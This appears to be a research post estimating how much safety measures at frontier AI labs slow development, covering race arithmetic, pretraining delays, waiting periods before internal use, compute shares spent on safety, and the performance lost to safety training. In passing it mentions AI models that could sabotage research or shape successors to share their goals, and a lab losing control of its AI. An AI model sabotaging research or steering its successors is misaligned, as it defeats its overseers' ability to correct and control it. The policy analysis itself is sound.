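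But time saved or lost at an earlier stage may shift the arrival of a dangerous capability by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which is less than a tenth of even a one-month spread.

Developers further back have a larger gap to close. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index. That score falls between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Some of the cybersecurity scores are based on only a few tests, but the result agrees with the lower end of Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months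 behind.

### Why public scores may hide the true gap

A public score shows when a model was released, but the company may have had the model for some time by then. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, two weeks before the public could use it. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported on 7 November that a research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture from 2008. That may have been the model Anthropic released two days later, but the system was using it for research before outsiders could compare it with rival models.

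Companies also choose when to release their products. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could arguably have released a chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and held back partly because it did not want to start a race. Comparing the two companies by release date would therefore have overstated OpenAI's lead.

Hidden models can therefore make the gap look too large or too small. If a company keeps its best model for internal use, its true lead may be months longer than the scores suggest. If it holds a finished model until a rival releases one, two companies that finished months apart can appear to have finished within days of each other. The eight days between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with a close race, but also with OpenAI having finished its model earlier and held it back.

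The scores are also imprecise relative to the gaps between developers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, Epoch's scores for the two models were 169 and 166. A three-point change corresponds to about two and a half months, as large as the whole gap between Google and the leaders.

The order of arrival also depends on the kind of work. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Tests by other organisations also disagree about which November model is ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2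 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work.

A general index tests the selection claim only indirectly, because a lab could lead on average and still be second to reach a particular dangerous capability. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 171 in October.

Finally, the observed gaps between companies already include the effects of each company's caution. If every company were equally careful, the gaps would shrink in the case where the leader is ahead because it cuts corners, but widen if the most capable company is also the most careful and its precautions have slowed it to the others' pace.

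### When the careless lab starts behind

The calculations so far assume that all the labs are equally good apart from the time one of them saves. If the careless lab would otherwise be behind, it must first save enough time to catch up.

In the five-lab example, suppose the careless lab would arrive on average one full spread later than each of its rivals if it took the same precautions as they do. Its chance of arriving first would then be about 5%. If cutting corners saves it half a spread, that chance rises to about 10%, but it is still the least likely of the five to arrive first. It would have to save a full spread to reach 20%, an equal chance with its rivals.

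If the spread is a month and a half, a developer that is six months behind starts four spreads back. Saving six weeks would leave it three spreads behind, with less than a 2% chance of beating any single leading lab. It would have to save about half a year to win by cutting safety corners. The selection claim therefore applies mainly to the few companies at the front, unless a group further back can save far more time than the leaders spend on safety.

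If the least cautious lab is already ahead, even a small time saving adds to its lead, but the larger that lead is, the more often the lab would have arrived first without it. The effect on the order of arrival therefore depends heavily on whether less cautious labs tend to be ahead or behind. That correlation may come from differences in engineering skill as well as in money and chips.

Labs' arrival times can also move together because labs share some of their luck. Most of them buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same papers and hire from the same group of researchers. A chip shortage or a published discovery can shift everyone's date by a similar amount without changing the order, so only the luck that labs don't share affects who wins.

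For this reason, a given saving can matter more than the uncertainty about dates would suggest. Suppose two labs have the same expected arrival date, each with a standard deviation of a year, and the correlation between their dates is 0.5. A lab that saves a year then has an 84% chance of arriving first, compared with 76% if the dates were independent. If the correlation were 0.99, the difference between the dates would have a standard deviation of only about seven weeks, so saving seven weeks would give the same 84% chance. People can therefore be unsure by years about when AI will automate AI research and still have good reason to think that a few weeks could decide which company gets there first. Gaps between companies are a better guide to the spread in the difference between their arrival dates than disagreement among forecasters is.

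### An experiment in which unsafe development is faster

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026 by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, examined what leads people to choose unsafe development. They recruited 471 people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technological race. Of these, 340 finished, and the main statistical analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants.

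In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe players also earned more in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the players chose differently, the Unsafe one earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps received 100 units (£2), and players who tied shared the prize.

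At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk.

The payoffs made the choice difficult. Two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn 59 units each. The table compares this with the expected earnings of a player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe. It also gives the share of Unsafe choices that participants made from the second round onwards.

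| Maximum risk | Expected earnings from always choosing Unsafe against an always-Safe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 units | 64% |
| 60% | 49 units | 56% |
| 90% | 12 units | 56% |

At the two higher risks, a player facing an always-Safe rival would have done better by also choosing Safe. But a player facing an always-Unsafe rival could expect 6.8 units from always choosing Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%, compared with 5.4 from staying Safe.

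Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. People in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than people in the other two.

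The other findings are more likely to be due to chance because they are exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed in advance to testing them. The clearest is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant after adjusting for each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates show that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

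Both players play the same number of rounds, and each Unsafe choice adds exactly half a step, so a player can fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the opponent. Differences in compute and failed training runs play no part. The experiment therefore shows how people react after being more careful than a rival, but not whether a weaker lab would become more careless than a stronger one.

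For the same reason, the winners' behaviour is not evidence for the selection claim. The paper reports that winners tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this within a pair, because the player with more Unsafe choices always has more steps. Luck doesn't affect how fast players move, so the spread in this section's arithmetic is zero and even the smallest saving decides the race. As in Han and colleagues' model, the setback doesn't change the order.

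The experiment fixed the speed advantage of cutting corners, so it can show how people behave when they know that doing so is faster, but not whether it is faster for real labs. If labs behaved like the participants, they would often respond to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless themselves. That would make the race more dangerous, but it would also reduce the first careless lab's lead, since its rivals would be saving time too. The participants were also members of the public, 44% of them South African, who played for small payments, and the risk fell only on the player who took it.

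Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in races of two to five players. The models followed very different strategies and sometimes lost track of the race even though they could recall its rules. Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often they chose Unsafe.

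## Which safety work delays development and which runs alongside it

Dropping two weeks of safety work can let a developer finish up to two weeks sooner, depending on whether anything else was waiting for that work to end. Project planners look for the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest finishing date. A delay to any task on this path delays the whole project, while other tasks have slack, meaning they can overrun by some amount before they hold anything up.

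### An invented schedule

Suppose a company needs 14 weeks to pretrain a model, 8 weeks for later training and 4 weeks for release tests. Testers can begin on an unfinished version, so three of the test weeks overlap with later training and the model comes out after 23 weeks. Later training ends a week before the release, which frees the chips, so the company can start pretraining its next model in week 23.

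Meanwhile, a separate team spends the first ten weeks on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. The company needs the results when later training begins in week 15, so this work has four weeks of slack. The table shows what three changes would do.

| Change | Later training ends | Release | Next pretraining run starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | End of week 22 | End of week 23 | Week 23 |
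| Two more weeks of interpretability research | End of week 22 | End of week 23 | Week 23 |
| Two more weeks of release tests | End of week 22 | End of week 25 | Week 23 |
| A security requirement that holds up pretraining for two weeks | End of week 24 | End of week 25 | Week 25 |

The extra interpretability research delays nothing. A rival that skipped it would save salaries and computing power, but would move faster only if it shifted those people or chips to a task that was holding it up. The extra release tests and the security requirement both postpone the release by two weeks, but only the security requirement postpones the next model.

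Slack can also disappear when other work gets faster. If the company learned to pretrain a model in 7 weeks and the interpretability research still took 10, later training would have to wait 3 weeks for the results. Safety work that causes no delay today could become a bottleneck if AI speeds up the rest of development more than safety work.

The schedule doesn't account for researchers using a new model to help build the next one. If they do, a precaution that keeps them from using the new model can slow development of the next one, even though the chips are available.

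### Sorting the main kinds of safety work

Developers publish few figures for how long each kind of safety work takes. It is easier to establish what has to wait for it.

| Safety work | What can run alongside other work | What may have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Filtering data for the next model while the current one trains | Pretraining, if the data is the last thing ready |
| Weight security | Most upgrades to buildings, networks and access rules | Pretraining and everything after it, if the developer requires the upgrade first |
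| Alignment training | Trials of new methods on small models | The finished model |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Tests of unfinished versions | Release or internal use, until the last round of tests ends |
| Outside evaluation | Work by evaluators based inside the company | Release, if evaluators receive only the finished model |
| Monitoring of internal use | Logging and reviewing what the model does | Wider internal use, if the controls aren't ready |
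| Staged release | Training the next model | Access for the general public |

Alignment training is the hardest of these to run alongside development, because it is one of the steps in making the model. An extra week of it adds a week to the training after pretraining, unless the company shortens another step or runs more of the work in parallel. Data filtering is usually less likely to cause delay, because the company can prepare data months before the chips are free and automate much of the work. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data. But if nobody finds a filtering mistake until after pretraining, the company might have to repeat part of the run or rely on other safeguards.

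How much testing delays a developer depends on how early testers can start. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule that would let testing overlap with training. During training, the developer would regularly set aside checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and register each with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing, though they could keep training it. The post suggests starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, partly because some problems take longer to find in more capable models. Examples are problems that appear only when many copies work together or when a task is very long.

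In the invented schedule with a 14-day rule, a checkpoint registered at the end of week 20 would be available to researchers at the end of week 22, just as training finished. They would have to wait until the end of week 24 for the finished version. For those two weeks they would use the earlier checkpoint, which might be only slightly worse. annawang also considered pausing training during the wait, but rejected this because developers would submit fewer checkpoints and because their training methods would keep improving while training was paused.

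Outside evaluation can also overlap with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has embedded evaluators from organisations including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with access like that of employees. They can study a model and the company's controls before training ends. An evaluator who receives only a finished model has to work in the weeks when the company would otherwise be releasing it.

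Regulation could turn safety work that runs alongside development into work that delays it. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal that companies complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. A company could write most of the assessment in advance. But if the law required it before training or internal use began, an unfinished assessment would delay a training run that was otherwise ready to start.

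Anthropic has also delayed models after training them. Amodei, quoted by Johnson, says the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both delays can cost money, but only the limit on internal use directly deprives researchers of a tool for building the next model. A staged release, like Google's for Gemini 4 Argon, can slow development even less, because researchers don't have to stop work on a successor.

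### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay comes at the start of the schedule. The company decided to put off pretraining until January for the sake of security and alignment, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. The six weeks are a delay to the start of pretraining, although Johnson's article treats them as a delay to a release. In the invented schedule, such a delay would push every later date back six weeks, including the release.

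Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining rather than to all of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Researchers can therefore keep testing ideas on smaller models and use what they learn in the January run. They can also keep improving models that have already finished pretraining.

Some of the six weeks may have been slack anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time and chips on those models' later training anyway. This is speculation, though the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in early November would be consistent with it. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic's chips and data would have been ready without the new security requirement.

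Other parts of the decision could delay development more than the pause itself. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running finished models) to safety-related projects. If those people would have made discoveries that the next models needed, the transfer slows capability research even after the January run begins. The transfer also reduces what the rest of the company can learn during the six-week pause.

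The six-week pause would delay development by the full six weeks if the dangerous capability required the new model and nothing learned during the pause made that model better or quicker to train. The delay would be much shorter if progress depended mainly on research that continued during the pause.

### Why the estimated delay is only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI could speed up its own development, thinks the second case is closer to the truth. Lifland adds that the group thinks its median estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

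Two and a half days is about 6% of six weeks. The estimate is therefore what one would expect if Anthropic's research went about 6% slower than usual for the length of the pause. (This is a way to picture the result, not the group's own calculation.)

Related work by the group helps explain why the loss could be so small. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not train models beyond those limits until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds. A company that later resumed larger runs could apply this "overhang" of unused discoveries all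 at once and return close to its original path.

They also find it plausible that further post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI that can automate AI research. If so, a company could postpone its next pretraining run and still improve the models that help its researchers.

By both arguments, a rival that refuses to pause gains less than it seems to, because its lead is temporary and the careful company can recover much of the lost ground when it starts its own run. But an overhang can also help the careless company. If everybody accepted a common limit for a year, a company that broke it would have a year of unused discoveries to apply, and Larsen and colleagues warn that others could get those discoveries through leaks or theft.

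### Why waiting periods add up

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei proposed that legislation start with a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and allow a government agency to extend it.

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect on two milestones. The earlier is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is as good as the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The later is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait would postpone the earlier milestone by a median of about two weeks and the later one by about four, if the company kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the earlier milestone by about two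 months and the later one by about three and a half to five months.

Making researchers wait to use each new model can delay development by more than the length of one wait, because each model helps to make the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model lets a company do research twice as fast as the previous one did. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the previous model do only as much as they could have done in seven days with the new one, so the next model arrives seven days late. The wait for that model then starts seven days late and adds another seven days of delay. After six models, the total delay is 42 days.

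If each model made research only 1.5 times as fast, the total would be 28 days, because the older model would be a better substitute. The delay per model does not depend on how long the model took to build, as long as the wait is shorter than the time between models. A seven-day loss is about 12% of a 60-day development cycle but 35% of a 20-day one. A fixed wait therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

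Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gets a larger total from a simpler calculation. He assumes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control and multiplies six by 14 days to get 84 days. He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which he says favours Amodei's plan. He objects that even 84 days would be far too little.

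Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their results agree fairly well with Lifland's but are not independent evidence, because both come from the same underlying model.

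By the same arithmetic, the estimate of two to three days for the pretraining delay looks surprisingly low. If the postponed model would have doubled the speed of research, going six weeks without it should set research back three weeks. The estimate makes sense only if Anthropic has other ways to keep improving the models its researchers use, or if better methods make up for most of the lost time. That depends on how much more post-training can improve existing models, and Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear how far post-training progress requires better pretrained models.

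### What the estimates assume

The estimates for waiting periods rest on the view that AI already speeds up AI research a great deal and will soon speed it up much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes one piece of evidence, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

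If AI contributed less to research than assumed, a waiting period would slow development less, because researchers would lose less by using an older model. Delaying pretraining might then slow development more, since progress could depend more on successive large training runs. Which of the two measures slows development more therefore depends on how much of the research AI has taken over.

Lifland also assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A company could weaken a real rule by describing many improvements as too small to count. Anthropic's commitment applies to models that advance the frontier, so its effect depends partly on which models the company decides meet that description. The published figures are medians of wide distributions, and nobody has yet observed the period of very fast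 progress they describe.

A waiting period can postpone dangerous capabilities that appear in later models, but not those a model already has when training ends, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

Much longer delays would require stronger rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies do AI research using only models that finished training about nine months earlier. It argues that this would slow the feedback from each model to the next and postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap on the computing power used for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of explosive progress by a year.

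### What the delays do to the order of arrival

The table applies these estimates to the earlier arithmetic for five otherwise equal labs. It assumes that four labs accept a measure, the fifth does not, and arrival times have a spread of two months. If all five labs were equally cautious, the fifth would have a 20% chance of coming first.

| Measure that four labs accept | Delay to those four | Fifth lab's chance of being first |
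|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay, if all six weeks count | 6 weeks | 39% |
| Pretraining delay, on the AI Futures Project's estimate | 2–3 days | 21% |
| 14-day wait, full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 26% |
| 14-day wait, automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 32% |
| 60-to-90-day wait, full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 49% |
| 60-to-90-day wait, automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 72–89% |

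The six-week delay strongly supports the selection claim if it pushes the milestone back by the full six weeks, but barely supports it if the milestone slips by only two or three days. Anyone who cites the length of a delay as the size of a competitor's gain is assuming that the milestone slips by the full delay, which is the hardest part of the question to settle.

A long wait before using models for research supports the selection claim much better. At the later milestone, a lab that ignored a 60-to-90-day wait would be more likely to win than its four rivals combined. The result still depends on the spread, which could change as AI takes over research. If the laggards began to cover the same ground in less time, the spread would shrink and every day saved would be more valuable. But the leader's better models could also let it pull further ahead, which would widen the spread.

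Anthropic adopted its measures unilaterally, so it is closer to being one careful lab among four less careful ones. By the same calculation, if only one lab accepted a six-week delay, its chance of coming first would fall from 20% to about 8% if all six weeks held back its development, but only to about 19% if two or three days did. A lab that alone lost two months to a longer waiting period would have about a 5% chance of automating AI research first. This may help explain why Amodei has adopted a 14-day wait but, as Häggström complains, will not adopt the longer one without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

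## What safety work costs in compute and model performance

Even when safety work doesn't delay a developer, it can use computing power that could have gone to capability research, and it can make the finished model weaker or more expensive to run. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, compute or time a developer loses by making a model safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021.

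The tax takes three forms, and none of them always costs time:

- Chips and researchers that work on safety don't work on capability. This slows a developer only if capability research would otherwise have had them.
- Safety training may make the finished model worse at other tasks. This slows a developer if the model then gives less help with building its successor, or if the lost ability is itself the milestone.
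- Filters and monitors use compute whenever the model runs. This slows a developer only if it finds that compute by taking chips away from research.

### How much time the safety compute would buy

The economist Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can be used to estimate how much a lab loses when it diverts compute to safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative calibration, this period lasts 18 months, and a lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

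At any given capability, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, which means that a fixed research share doubles the pace every year, even before counting the help of better AI. A lab with a smaller share takes longer to do the same research, but does more of it later, when it has more chips. If x is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research and T is the arrival time in months, then

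2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

With x = 50, the formula gives T = 18 months. If the lab drops all its safety research and moves the compute into capability research, x rises to 55. The square root is then 0.953 and the final bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 2.743. T is 12 times the base-2 logarithm of that number, or 17.47 months. The lab arrives 0.53 months (about 16 days) sooner.

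The table applies the formula to other ways of dividing the compute.

| Division of compute | Research share | Arrival | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 5% safety, 45% customers | 50% | 18.0 months | None |
| No safety, research gets all of its share | 55% | 17.5 months | 16 days earlier |
| No safety, research and customers split its share in proportion | 52.6% | 17.7 months | 9 days earlier |
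| 25% safety, with the increase taken from research | 30% | 21.0 months | 3 months later |
| 25% safety, with the increase taken from customers | 50% | 18.0 months | None |
| 5% safety, nothing for customers | 95% | 14.6 months | 3.4 months earlier |

None of the inputs was measured. The 18 months comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the division of compute, the doubling time and the square root. But the 16-day figure doesn't change much under other assumptions. If research speed rose in full proportion to compute, the most favourable case the model allows, dropping safety research would save 22 days. With the square root, it would save 10 days if the period were 9 months instead of 18, and 22 days if it were 36 months.

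In the earlier calculation for five equal labs with a two-month spread, saving 16 days raises one lab's chance of coming first from 20% to 27%. The selection claim is stronger if careful labs spend much more on safety than in the baseline. If four labs gave safety a 25% share, taken from research, and the fifth stayed at 5%, the fifth would come first about 65% of the time.

Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning at the baseline needs no dedicated compute, so a lab that dropped its safety research to gain those 16 days would still learn how to make its models safe, but at half the speed.

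### Taking compute from customers

The table also shows that the lab could save more than three months by taking chips from its customers, but only about two weeks by taking them from safety. Customers' compute could also go to safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources of compute for that work and finds that taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the paper's baseline, a lab that does so early enough lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best tested rule that also slows capability research gives a probability within one percentage point of that.

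In these models, a lab can be much more careful without being any slower if it accepts worse service for its customers. But Gan assumes that a lab's compute grows at the same rate whatever it does, and in practice customers pay for the chips. A real lab that turned customers away might have less to spend on its next data centre, and its safety work would then slow it down a year or two later.

### What makes the labs in the model race

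*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* was written mainly to explain why labs go so fast. In the paper, three racing labs finish in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit. They race because one of them will win a prize for commercial leadership, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

Gan measures the pressure to race by how much one more month of delay would have to reduce danger before a lab accepted it. For a racing lab, the figure is 8.3% a month. Of this, about 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from the lab counting only its own share of the danger it causes, and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

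Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. The result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that choice. It isn't evidence that competition really is that strong, or that it is nearly the whole explanation.

It is also less clear how much competition contributes to the danger. If the prize stops depending on speed while labs still ignore the danger they impose on each other, 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears. If labs first take that danger fully into account, the same change closes only another 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the average falls to 44%, so competition is no longer the larger cause.

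Even with this much pressure to race, cutting safety compute barely improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A 16-day head start raises that chance only from 33.3% to 34.2%, because arriving early in this contest improves the odds but doesn't guarantee a win.

Requiring more safety work can even speed labs up. When every lab in Gan's model must devote 25% of its compute to safety, racing becomes less dangerous, so the labs raise their research share to 75% and leave nothing for customers. They would then finish in 15.8 months instead of 18, according to the arrival formula. Real labs would be unlikely to go that far, because they also want revenue from customers, which the model leaves out of their goals.

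### What labs actually spend

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That percentage excludes compute for customers, so it is not directly comparable to Gan's 5%. As a share of research compute alone, safety gets about 9% in Gan's baseline (5 of 55 percentage points).

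Anthropic's share was therefore somewhat lower than the model's. If Anthropic moved all of that compute into capability research, the formula implies it would gain about ten days over an 18-month period. One week at one company is weak evidence, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to change if labs agreed to slow down together. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are meant to monitor such figures.

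The financial cost of safety work is easier to notice than the delay it causes. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, devoting 6% of that half to safety work would cost around $300 million a quarter. A lab might well cut safety work to save that much, even if it gained little speed.

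Labs may also give capability research more than half of their compute. In a hypothetical disclosure that Larsen and Dean use to illustrate their proposal, capability research gets 66% of compute when nobody is slowing down. Adding five percentage points to that share would be a smaller proportional increase, and the saving in Gan's formula would fall from 16 days to 12.

Staff numbers are harder to find. *How much of AI labs research is safety* uses publications as a substitute, with a language model sorting the titles of each lab's research outputs into safety, capabilities and other work to estimate how the safety share changed over time. According to the post, Google DeepMind shouldn't be compared directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because its data came from a list of papers and theirs came from posts on company websites. Publications probably overstate the share of staff who work on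 safety, since labs have more reason to keep capability research secret. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects in November, which shows that staffing can change quickly, but the share of staff working on safety can't be calculated without the size of the teams.

Gan's model doesn't account for researchers. If good researchers are scarcer than compute, and safety work employs some of the best, moving them to capability research could help a developer more than the formula suggests.

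### Performance lost in the finished model

Researchers measure the second form of the tax by comparing a model's scores before and after safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning models for safety, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model. If performance stays level or improves, there is no tax.

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model would be open-weight, so Moonshot could not withdraw it later. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it didn't want an open model to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

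*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at hacking as later training continued, although nobody was trying to teach it that. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the filtering. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, working from the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. A model passed a task if it ran code of its choice on the target within three attempts. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%.

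The filtering left most of the dangerous ability in place. Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. K3.1 Pro was still competitive at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. These scores don't show whether the unfiltered version would have programmed better, because the published comparison covers only hacking.

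Whether the lost 9.5 points count as a tax depends on the milestone. The loss may hardly matter to a lab that wants to automate AI research. If the milestone is the ability to carry out cyberattacks, the filtering directly delays it, as Moonshot intended. By Constantin's account of Moonshot's results, the unfiltered Kimi scored above DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash (85.7%), but the released version scored below it. This resembles the selection claim on a small scale, although it doesn't show that DeepSeek was less careful, and Moonshot says the best closed models were ahead of its own anyway.

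Training a model to follow people's wishes can make it more useful. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on examples written by people and on people's rankings of its answers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

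InstructGPT's training also lowered its scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the new training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises later work by Lin and colleagues, which found that this kind of training reduced performance in the same two areas and in answering general questions. But a developer that skipped the training to avoid those losses would have had a model that people liked much less.

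### Safety training and reasoning

Recent evidence that safety training lowers performance comes mostly from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them better at solving problems but raised their score for harmful answers by 43.7%. Safety training then made them less harmful but lowered their accuracy on reasoning problems.

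According to the survey, the study tried two sets of safety examples, and the set that made models safer also reduced their accuracy more. This looks like a real trade-off, but it comes from adding safety in a separate step after a model has been taught to reason, and a frontier developer can mix the two kinds of training.

Other researchers have since looked for ways to make models safer with less loss of performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes several of them. One group took its safety examples from an existing reasoning model, and another froze the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning and trained only the rest. A third found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples contained shorter chains of reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* chooses examples of medium difficulty and rewards the model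 for answers that a program can check.

Developers can also begin safety work earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text about AI to the pretraining data, which made models better aligned and had only a marginal effect on their general abilities. The method needs no new algorithm and fits into existing training. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and barely reduces performance.

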